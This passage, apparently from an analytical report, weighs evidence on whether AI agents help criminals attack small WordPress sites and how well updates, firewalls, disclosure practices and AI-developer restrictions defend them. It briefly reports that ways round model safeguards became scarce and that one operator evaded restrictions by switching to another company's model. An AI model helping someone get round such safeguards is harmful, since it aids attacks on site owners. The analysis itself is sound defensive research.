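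Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is a reasonable reading, but no novices took part in the second study. The people using the agent knew that each challenge had a solution and could tell when the agent had found it. A beginner attacking real sites might waste days on targets without the flaw, or believe an agent that wrongly reported success. CyberScoop's reporter shows that a beginner can overcome such difficulties at least once. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that nobody was defending the systems, and that the tests leave out any help AI gives defenders.

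In one run, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. This complicates the test because the second model had less to do. It is also a realistic danger for hacked websites, since an agent that finds another criminal's webshell may not need to find a vulnerability itself.

The trial and the retest were only months apart but suggest very different levels of threat. Results like the first trial's go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that pace had held, the length would have grown about tenfold between August 2025, when the newest models in the trial came out, and December 2026.

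### Weaker comparisons

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a hacking contest. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. By Hack The Box's count, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

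The pattern resembles RAND's, with larger gains among lower-ranked teams. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those willing to set up an agent may have been more skilled or more determined than the rest. Low rank is also a poor measure of skill, because a capable team that tried one challenge and then stopped would rank near the bottom. If the company compared the top 5% of each group, it compared 6 AI teams with about 48 human ones. The contest covered several fields of security, according to IT Brief New Zealand, so the ratios only partly reflect attacks on websites.

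In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent system on tasks from a national security competition. The case can show where a beginner gets stuck or trusts the agent too much, but it can't measure uplift because it has no comparison group.

### Speed, success and the number of victims

These studies measure whether people succeed and how long they take. Neither result directly shows how many more websites would be hacked, because criminals can already run exploits that other people have written. The figures in this example are invented.

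| Attacker | Own exploits per month | Sites entered with published exploits | Extra sites entered with own exploits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Novice with AI | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Expert without AI | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expert with AI | 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

With AI, the novice and the expert each break into 50% more sites, but the expert adds twice as many victims because he started with twice as many. If novices greatly outnumber experts, their smaller gains could add up to more victims. AI could also add victims without helping anyone write an exploit, for instance by running several campaigns at once for a criminal who used to manage one.

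Who gains most from a model depends on the task. In a trial, someone else has chosen the target and a correct answer is easy to recognise, so novices mainly lack technical knowledge, which a model can supply. A real criminal also has to choose a flaw worth exploiting, notice when the model is wrong and make money from the result. Experience helps with all of these, so experts might gain more than novices from the same model outside a trial.

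### What criminals say to each other

The largest study of criminal forums supports that possibility. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages and found 97,895 threads containing AI-related terms between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

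Forum members who could already program found AI useful for ordinary coding, much as programmers in legal jobs do. Beginners got little from it and mostly preferred ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible accounts of anyone using a language model to discover a new flaw. AI made more difference in fraud, romance scams and the mass production of web pages to attract search traffic. They advise governments and companies not to panic.

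A local language model labelled only 2.7% of the threads as being about AI-assisted coding or hacking. That figure is a poor measure of how many criminals use AI. The search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads probably had nothing to do with AI. About a fifth of the threads the model selected were also irrelevant. The researchers' own reading is better evidence than the percentage.

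An update to 10 July 2026 raised the total to 175,290 threads, a 79% increase in seven months, which could reflect more talk about AI or more forums in the collection. From January onwards, forum members adopted Claude for coding in large numbers. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from Claude, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it. The agents they discussed mostly handled dull administrative work.

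Some of these findings concern v, the value of a hacked site in the break-even model. People who run spam websites reported that their income had fallen from 2024 onwards, and they blamed chatbots and Google's AI summaries. If spam on hacked sites has also lost value, the bakery's search ranking is now worth less to an intruder. But some forum members were producing more pages to make up for the lower return on each, and others were trying to influence what chatbots recommend. Either could create new demand for hacked sites.

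In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, up to January 2026, in nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. They conclude that generative AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, while those concerned with carrying out fraud and laundering money remain "largely untouched". Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, saw the clearest effects in fraud and few in hacking. The two studies can both be right, because people in a hacking community discuss new tools whether or not they use them in crimes. Dread's communities are also mainly about financial fraud, and neither study covers private groups.

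### Official forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its main forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The report uses phrases such as "almost certainly" and "unlikely" for fixed ranges of probability. Its most relevant judgement for small sites is that AI will almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which will increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. NCSC also expects a "digital divide" between organisations that keep up and a large number that don't, and says novice criminals will gain "from a low base".

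The NCSC thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. This is little reassurance for the bakery's owner, because mass attacks on plugins aren't advanced, and criminals have automated most of the steps in these attacks for years.

The agency's tone has since become more urgent. In November 2026 its chief, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). He gave the warning because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale, and did not claim that AI had invented new kinds of attack. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* extended the warning to all organisations. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New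 Zealand, the UK and the US had issued a similar joint statement in June, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

Officials cited the surge in newly discovered flaws as evidence for the warning, but Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Wordfence's figures for early 2026 show the same gap. The warning is therefore a forecast, and the agency has some interest in people taking it seriously, since the same annual review sets out £130 million of new AI-based defence programmes. The agency also has classified intelligence that outsiders can't check, which could make its forecast better than the public evidence suggests.

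Many of the most alarming predictions concern victims other than small sites. The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China and Russia will routinely use AI in their operations. Horne's comment in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* is more relevant to small sites, because he expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, though he too was discussing national infrastructure.

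The NCSC's incident counts also leave out most small sites. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which the agency rated 80 as nationally significant. Wordfence found malware on 474,000 websites worldwide in one quarter. Thousands more small British businesses could have spam on their websites without visibly changing the NCSC's figures.

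### How large is the change?

Sperisen and colleagues make the best experimental case for a large change. People using chatbots in 2025 failed at tasks that an agent completed cheaply and quickly a few months later, and anyone able to install the agent can try the same tasks. Hughes and colleagues would reply that a lack of technical skill never held most criminals back, because ready-made tools were plentiful and the difficult parts were organising the work and getting paid.

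That reply is convincing for popular plugins, where someone usually publishes an exploit soon after the fix. It is much weaker for a plugin on 2,000 sites, because there may be no exploit to copy. An agent that writes one gives the novice something the forums don't supply. The trials don't test this case, and few forum members would have had reason to discuss it before agents became good enough at writing exploits.

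The sceptics' best evidence is the lack of a trade in AI-based hacking tools and guides on criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were transforming hacking, forum members would be selling these, as they did with earlier innovations. But a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep it quiet, and criminals who use general-purpose agents may not need a market for specialist tools and guides. When forum members asked for certain kinds of automated bot, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, which could already do much of the work. The same may now be true of exploits. The forum data also end a week before the July WordPress flaw became public, and CloudSEK's operator, who had thousands of hacked sites and a team of agents, was most active after that date.

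Hughes and colleagues are very critical of the AI industry, but they are also positive about its safeguards. They found that ways of getting round them had become scarce and seldom worked for more than a week, which fits the refusals in RAND's trial. Safeguards probably slow casual users down, but they are less of an obstacle to someone like the operator CloudSEK described, who sent his requests to a different company's model.

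A third view is that defenders will benefit most. The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them. Martin describes a government project that used AI to look for weaknesses in government networks. Officials had planned a four-week pilot but expanded it into live systems, where it found hundreds of possible problems, some critical.

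The NCSC itself says this advantage depends on investment and good management. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can afford to use it on a few chosen targets. Attackers also tolerate failure better, because a faulty automatic repair can harm a site far more than a failed exploit harms an attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the need for reliability among the disadvantages of defence.

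Owners of small sites would also find it hard to use the defenders' advantage because they control so little of their sites. Hosting companies and plugin authors control most of the rest, and they can spread the cost of AI over thousands of customers. If defenders do have the advantage on small sites, it will probably be because these companies and authors used AI on the owners' behalf.

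## Tests of the defences that small sites depend on

The WordPress project, hosting companies and firewall vendors can protect a small site without its owner doing anything. The value of each defence depends on how many sites it reaches, how soon it arrives and how many attacks it stops. Most of the figures come from companies describing their own products, but the WordPress flaw of July 2026 tested several of these defences in the same week.

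### Automatic and forced updates

A standard WordPress site checks the project's servers for a new version about twice a day and installs small security releases automatically. Visits to the site trigger the check, so a site with very few visitors may update late. For the July flaw, WordPress also forced the update on sites running the affected versions, because it considered the flaw too dangerous to leave the update to their owners.

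The evidence is less clear about which sites a forced update misses. Eye Security (2026), which responded to some of the July attacks, thinks the update "almost certainly" saved a very large number of sites. But it warns that forced updates don't reliably reach sites whose owners have switched off automatic updates, and it did not check how many sites this one reached. Nebula Design adds that some hosting arrangements block automatic updates. The hosting company Pantheon, for example, asked its customers to apply the July update themselves from its dashboard (*WordPress 7.0.2 Security Release now available*, 2026).

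Updates can also fail without the owner noticing, for instance when WordPress lacks permission to change its own files. While repairing its customers' sites, Canadian Web Hosting (2026) found that the normal updater does not run on suspended accounts, because suspension cuts the site off from its database. The vulnerable files are still on the server.

Four estimates of how many sites remained vulnerable differ by a factor of more than ten. One estimate, 18%, comes from *wp2shell* (2026), a blog post in which the hosting company Falcon Internet quotes a dashboard run by Defiant, the company behind Wordfence. The post gets the date of the fix wrong by a day, so its figure deserves some caution. The highest estimate comes from a study by the hosting company 20i, which Rijo (2026) describes in *20i finds 88% of WordPress sites running outdated software as attacks rise*.

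| Origin of the estimate | Date | Vulnerable | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, a consultant | July | Less than 15% | About 3,500 sampled WordPress sites |
| Canadian Web Hosting | By 7 August | About 5% | Copies of WordPress on its shared servers |
| Defiant, quoted by Falcon Internet | Mid-August | About 18% | Checked sites that had run an affected version |
| 20i, described by Rijo | Published 25 September | About 56% | More than 44 million WordPress sites |

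The 56% is my calculation

 from 20i's count of 24.79 million sites on the affected versions, and it can't be a good description of September. Wordfence would surely have noticed the victims if more than half of all WordPress sites had stayed open to a mass attack for two months. The study took its version numbers from BuiltWith, a service that tracks the technology behind websites, and those numbers look old. They put 68% of sites on version 6, whereas W3Techs had already found version 7 on 55.4% of WordPress sites by 11 August.

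If the 20i data mostly describe sites before the fix, they suggest that a little over half of WordPress sites were originally affected, and Defiant's 18% of those would be about 10% of all WordPress sites. That is twice the share at Canadian Web Hosting, which is reasonably close for such different samples. The forced update therefore seems to have left roughly 5% to 10% of WordPress sites vulnerable after a month. Wordfence also expected that most sites were no longer vulnerable, but it inferred this from the forced updates and did not count sites.

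These figures don't show how many owners would have updated anyway. To measure the effect of forcing the update, WordPress would have to compare the July release with an ordinary security release, using the version numbers that sites report when they check for updates.

Updating can itself be risky. The WordPress (2026) release notes for 28 October describe a flaw in the upgrade process that could let an attacker run code on a site during the update. Two days later, Arghire reported that attackers were trying to exploit a newly fixed flaw that depended on precise timing, apparently the same one. An update usually takes less than a minute, so each site was in danger only briefly, but an automatic release updates many sites on the same day. Refusing the update would have been worse, because the release also fixed at least eleven other flaws.

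### Plugin updates

Automatic updates for WordPress plugins are off by default. Owners have to turn them on, and many would rather test each update first in case it breaks an order form.

The developer of Burst Statistics, a plugin that counts visitors, released a fix on 12 May 2026 for a flaw that let strangers act as the site's administrator. Two days later, on 14 May, Wordfence made the flaw public, and attacks began the same day. By then about 115,000 of the plugin's 200,000 sites were still unpatched, according to Daily Security Review's *Burst Statistics CVE-2026-8181 Draws 7,400 Attacks in 24 Hours* (2026).

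The estimate of 115,000 unpatched sites is 200,000 installations minus about 85,000 downloads of the fixed version. It would be too low if some sites downloaded the fix twice or if some downloads were first-time installations on new sites. But the flaw existed only in the two versions before the fix, so sites running older versions were not vulnerable to it. The number of vulnerable sites could therefore be well below 115,000.

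The 7,400 in the article's title is the number of attacks that Wordfence blocked in 24 hours. The article later describes it as the number of sites attacked, but the two counts differ because one site can receive hundreds of requests.

The fix reached at most 43% of the plugin's sites in two days. The forced update to WordPress itself in July probably reached a much larger share. Card found fewer than 15% of sites vulnerable soon after that release, although his sample included sites the flaw had never affected. WordPress can also force a plugin update, but it seldom does, and someone still has to write the fix.

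Often nobody releases a fix. WPVulnerability's *How dangerous are WordPress vulnerabilities?* (2026), based on a public database of flaws, counts 1,107 flaws in themes between January and November 2026, of which 740 (67%) had no fix. Some of the most recent ones may still get one. For the rest, automatic updates don't help, and the owner has to remove the theme or rely on a firewall.

The flaws recorded in the same database also seem to be getting easier to exploit on many sites at once. In 2026, 77% of them required no action from a victim, up from 56% in 2025, and 57% required no account on the site, up from 50%. Part of the change may be due to Patchstack's narrower rules since June, which would have excluded many flaws that require a contributor's account, even if plugins contained as many of them as before.

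### Firewalls and virtual patches

A virtual patch can protect a site from a flaw when no fix exists or the site's owner hasn't installed one. A firewall vendor studies the flaw, writes a rule that detects attacks on it, and sends the rule to its customers' firewalls. The firewall can run on the vendor's network in front of the site, on the hosting company's server, or inside WordPress as a plugin. The faulty code stays in place, so the site is protected only while the rule is active and detects the attack.

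Rules for the July flaw reached different owners at very different times.

| Firewall | When its rule arrived | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 17 July | Customers on all plans, if their traffic passed through its network |
| Wordfence, paid | 17 July | Paying customers |
| Imunify360 | Morning of 18 July | Every site on the servers where it runs |
| Wordfence, free | Due on 16 August | Users of the free plugin |

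Wordfence always gives free users new rules 30 days after paying customers get them. In July, the free rule was due four weeks after the mass attack began. By then, only owners who hadn't installed the WordPress update still needed the rule, and for them it was dangerously late. The delay gives owners a reason to pay, and their payments fund the research behind the rules. But owners who can't afford the subscription are probably also less likely to have anyone looking after updates.

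Imunify360, a security product that hosting companies install on their servers, had rules against the flaw in place about 12 hours after its team heard of it. That was too late for the first attempts Patchstack saw, but before the mass attack began, by ELLIO's estimate. Imunify360's maker counted more than 29 million blocked attempts, and the daily number rose to over nine million within four days of the release. Site owners didn't have to install or configure anything, which especially helps forgotten sites.

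A hosting company can say truthfully that it has deployed a blocking rule while some of its sites remain unprotected. After InstaWP, a hosting company, deployed its own block, it found the rule missing from some sites. It then wrote a program to add the missing rules and ran it until every production server reported full coverage.

More seriously, Jong reports that almost all the firewall rules published in the first hours after the July release, including Patchstack's own, shared a gap that let attackers evade them. Before publishing its findings on 22 July, Patchstack warned the affected security companies and WordPress, which passed the warning on to the major hosting companies. Patchstack had started to see attackers use the gap on the evening of 21 July, and hosting companies also reported this.

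Jong also writes that two rules accounted for 99.9% of the attempts Patchstack blocked. That percentage is a share of blocked attempts only, so it doesn't show how often the defences succeeded. Working that out would require the number of customers' sites that attackers broke into, which Jong's article doesn't give. Imunify360's 29 million has the same limitation.

Vendors could close such gaps by writing broader rules, but these can block legitimate visitors or stop the site from working. UT Austin RSOC warns, for example, that one simple way of blocking the July attack also breaks WordPress's page editor.

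### How many attacks hosting companies block

Patchstack tried to measure firewall protection in 2025 by attacking test sites at popular hosting companies. In its first test, which used flaws that criminals were known to exploit, the hosts' defences stopped 12% of the WordPress-specific attacks. In a second test with more flaws, including some not specific to WordPress, they stopped 26%.

The text of Patchstack's report doesn't give the number of companies or attacks. If the first test had involved 50 attacks, for example, 12% would be six blocked attacks, and blocking a few more or fewer would change the percentage considerably. The second test added attacks that general-purpose firewalls detect more easily, so the rise to 26% doesn't mean that hosts improved.

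Patchstack also sells a competing kind of protection to hosting companies, and its report offers them a free test of their defences. Patchstack chose which flaws to test, so it could have favoured those that its competitors handle badly. Missing authorization is a likely example. A request that exploits it can look identical to a normal one from a logged-in user, and a firewall without rules for that plugin has no basis for blocking it.

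That is also a good reason to think the low figures are broadly right, since missing authorization is so common in plugins that a general firewall will struggle whoever runs the test. Patchstack found that similar combinations of products performed very differently across hosts, which it attributes to how each company had configured its firewall. A small site's owner has no practical way to check how well a host has configured its firewall before buying a plan.

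In PACEbench, by contrast, every AI agent failed against targets behind a firewall. The results may differ because those agents had to devise attacks that would get past the firewall, while Patchstack presumably used exploits it already knew to work. An independent laboratory could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing its list of flaws in advance and testing all the vendors, including Patchstack, on the same sites.

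### AI in the hands of defenders

Defenders use AI for three main jobs: finding flaws, sorting reports and writing fixes. The best data is on finding flaws. Wordfence says PRISM, its flaw-finding system, found 202 flaws and worked fully autonomously, but doesn't give the cost or the number of false alarms. It also doesn't say how many sites used the affected plugins, so the count doesn't show how many sites became safer.

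The notes for WordPress's October release list twelve flaws or groups of flaws. The project's own security team reported five of them alone and shared the credit for a sixth, and Anthropic reported two. It isn't clear from the notes whether a model found any of the twelve, though that seems likely for Anthropic's. An outside researcher, rather than Anthropic or the security team, reported the most dangerous one, a flaw in the upgrade process.

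A backlog of unsorted reports delays fixes. Wordfence says its sorting tool, Eclipse, has "massively accelerated" its work, but it gives no times from before and after. The security company Elastic has published figures for its own bug bounty programme. In *Agents vs. agents*, Kakavas puts the cost of automated sorting at $2 per report and says it works "85% as well as a human".

At that price, sorting the 1,718 reports that Wordfence received in March 2026 would have cost about $3,400. Checking each by hand at $25 to $50 would have cost $43,000 to $86,000. But if "85%" means the share of decisions the system gets right, and its error rate is the same for valid and invalid reports, it would have wrongly rejected about 48 of the 318 reports that Wordfence accepted. One of those could describe a flaw that attackers later exploit on thousands of sites. A system that passed doubtful reports to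 a person would cost more but reject fewer valid ones. Plugin reports may also be harder to sort than Elastic's, because they concern code by many different authors.

There is less evidence about AI-written fixes. Wrigley mentions that WordPress now uses AI to help write fixes as well as to sort reports. WordPress announced its security effort with goals such as better testing before each release and an empty queue of reports, but the announcement has no results yet. WordPress's plugin team also runs automated checks on new plugins. These can catch known bad patterns but are less suited to detecting a missing permission check.

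Speed alone is not enough to judge an AI-written fix, because a fix can be incomplete, as the first fix for WPIDE was. A useful test would record how often a model's fix stops both the original exploit and variations on it, and leaves the plugin working. Models that are good at attacking plugins could do much of that testing.

### When to publish the details

Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Once the fix is out, they have to decide how much to explain and when, even though attackers can already learn a good deal from the fix itself.

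In July, several companies tried to slow attackers down. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026), published on the day of the release, left out technical details to protect users while their sites updated. Searchlight Cyber withheld its full account until Monday, by which time the attacks ELLIO recorded had peaked.

Withholding the details until Monday may still have helped, since most attackers that weekend used only the easier half of the attack. Publishing them on Friday might have enabled more attackers to carry out the full takeover by Saturday. There is no way to know whether it would have, but the delay did site owners very little harm, since they only needed to know that they should update.

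Other defenders did need the details. Firewall vendors can't write a precise rule without understanding the flaw, and the gap in the early rules shows the risk of rushing to write them from the same public exploits. Eye Security had to know what traces the attack leaves to build its free scanner for hacked sites. Sharing details privately with hosts and vendors first, as Patchstack did with the firewall gap, meets most of these needs. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and small hosting companies may not be included.

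The Burst Statistics case suggests that a quiet period can work better for plugins. Attacks began the day Wordfence announced the flaw, two days after the fix became available, and up to 85,000 sites had updated by then. Fewer people watch an ordinary plugin's code than WordPress's, so attackers may not have noticed the fix until the announcement. That advantage will shrink if criminals have agents compare every new plugin version with the previous one, a repetitive task that agents do cheaply.

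On 22 September, WordPress (2026) released a fix for a critical flaw and described the flaw in general terms while it was still preparing the fix for older versions. It supports only the newest version but provides security fixes as far back as version 4.7 "as a courtesy". Owners of sites on those older versions could therefore read about the flaw before they could fix it. Waiting until every version was ready would have prevented this, but it would have left other sites exposed for longer to anyone who already knew about the flaw. Because most sites run recent versions, releasing early was probably right, although it would have been better to finish the fixes for the most common older versions first.

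### Restrictions by AI developers

AI companies try to prevent criminals from using their models for hacking. They train models to refuse certain requests, watch accounts for misuse, close those they consider malicious, and reserve their most capable security models for approved users.

The main difficulty is that attackers and defenders ask AI models for the same things. Kues, who found the July flaw, asked a model to search WordPress for a way in, and a criminal could have made the same request. An AI company that refused all such requests would have prevented a discovery that probably saved many sites. A company that allows them has to use the user's identity and behaviour to tell attackers from defenders, and these are easier to check when the user is a large security firm than when the user is a volunteer who wrote a plugin.

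Restrictions on AI models already hinder defenders, as Sucuri's guest researcher found. They also slow casual attackers more than determined ones like the operator CloudSEK described, who used another company's model.

Wordfence's founder, Mark Maunder, argues that limiting access to AI models can't work. He points out that the makers of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, plan to let anyone download them, after which nobody could withdraw them. He considers both models close to the best American ones. He adds that even modest models can find flaws when skilled people build good software around them.

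Maunder is right that restrictions can't keep these abilities from criminals permanently, but they could delay criminals by some months. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws with the restricted models. The benefit to small sites is limited because many attacks on them use old, public exploits that require no model. Restrictions can help these owners most by slowing the search for new flaws in rarely used plugins, because criminals without the models would have to do that search themselves.

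### The EU's reporting rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts, including software. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

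The law covers plugin makers who sell to customers in the EU, wherever the makers are based. It exempts free, open-source software that isn't supplied as part of a business. A volunteer's free plugin is therefore normally exempt, but a free plugin that exists to sell a paid version is probably covered.

Patchstack's report says that in 2026 every commercial plugin will need a formal programme for receiving reports of flaws. The Act as adopted does not require a policy for receiving reports until December 2027, when its broader duties on handling flaws begin. Patchstack provides such programmes to plugin makers, so it benefits if they believe the deadline is earlier.

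The reporting rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. They may help authorities see which plugins are under attack and warn hosting companies. But attackers often try the most useful WordPress flaws within hours, so a report sent on time could still arrive long after the attacks began. The duty to report also starts only when the developer learns of an attack, and a developer who has stopped reading email may never learn of one. The Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and most plugin developers are small.

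### Who can act within hours

WordPress released the July fix on a Friday. The bakery's owner would have had to read and understand the announcement and update the site that evening to beat the first attackers. Few owners of small sites could do that even once, and they have had to deal with two further urgent flaws in WordPress core since.

Some dangers are outside the owner's control. In October, the same month as the upgrade flaw, another flaw called PHP2Shell affected PHP itself. Koudal points out in *WordPress security warnings* that updating WordPress does not fix it. The fix is to update PHP on the server, which on shared hosting is the hosting company's job.

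Owners can still prepare by switching on automatic updates for plugins, removing plugins that no longer get fixes, deleting old copies of the site and choosing a hosting plan that includes updates. Each step takes far less time than responding to an emergency, and the first three are free.

The WordPress project can get a fix to most sites within a day or two, and it chooses when to release the fix, which is when attackers and sites start racing to act on it. It now plans to schedule security releases, which would let hosting companies have staff ready instead of calling them in on a Friday night. A plugin's author is often the only person who can fix the plugin.

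Hosting companies can do the most for sites that nobody looks after, because they can search whole servers and change files without waiting for a site's owner to reply. Canadian Web Hosting leaves WordPress updates to customers on its unmanaged plans, but in the summer of 2026 it repaired vulnerable copies on its shared servers, backing up each one first and then checking that the live sites still worked.
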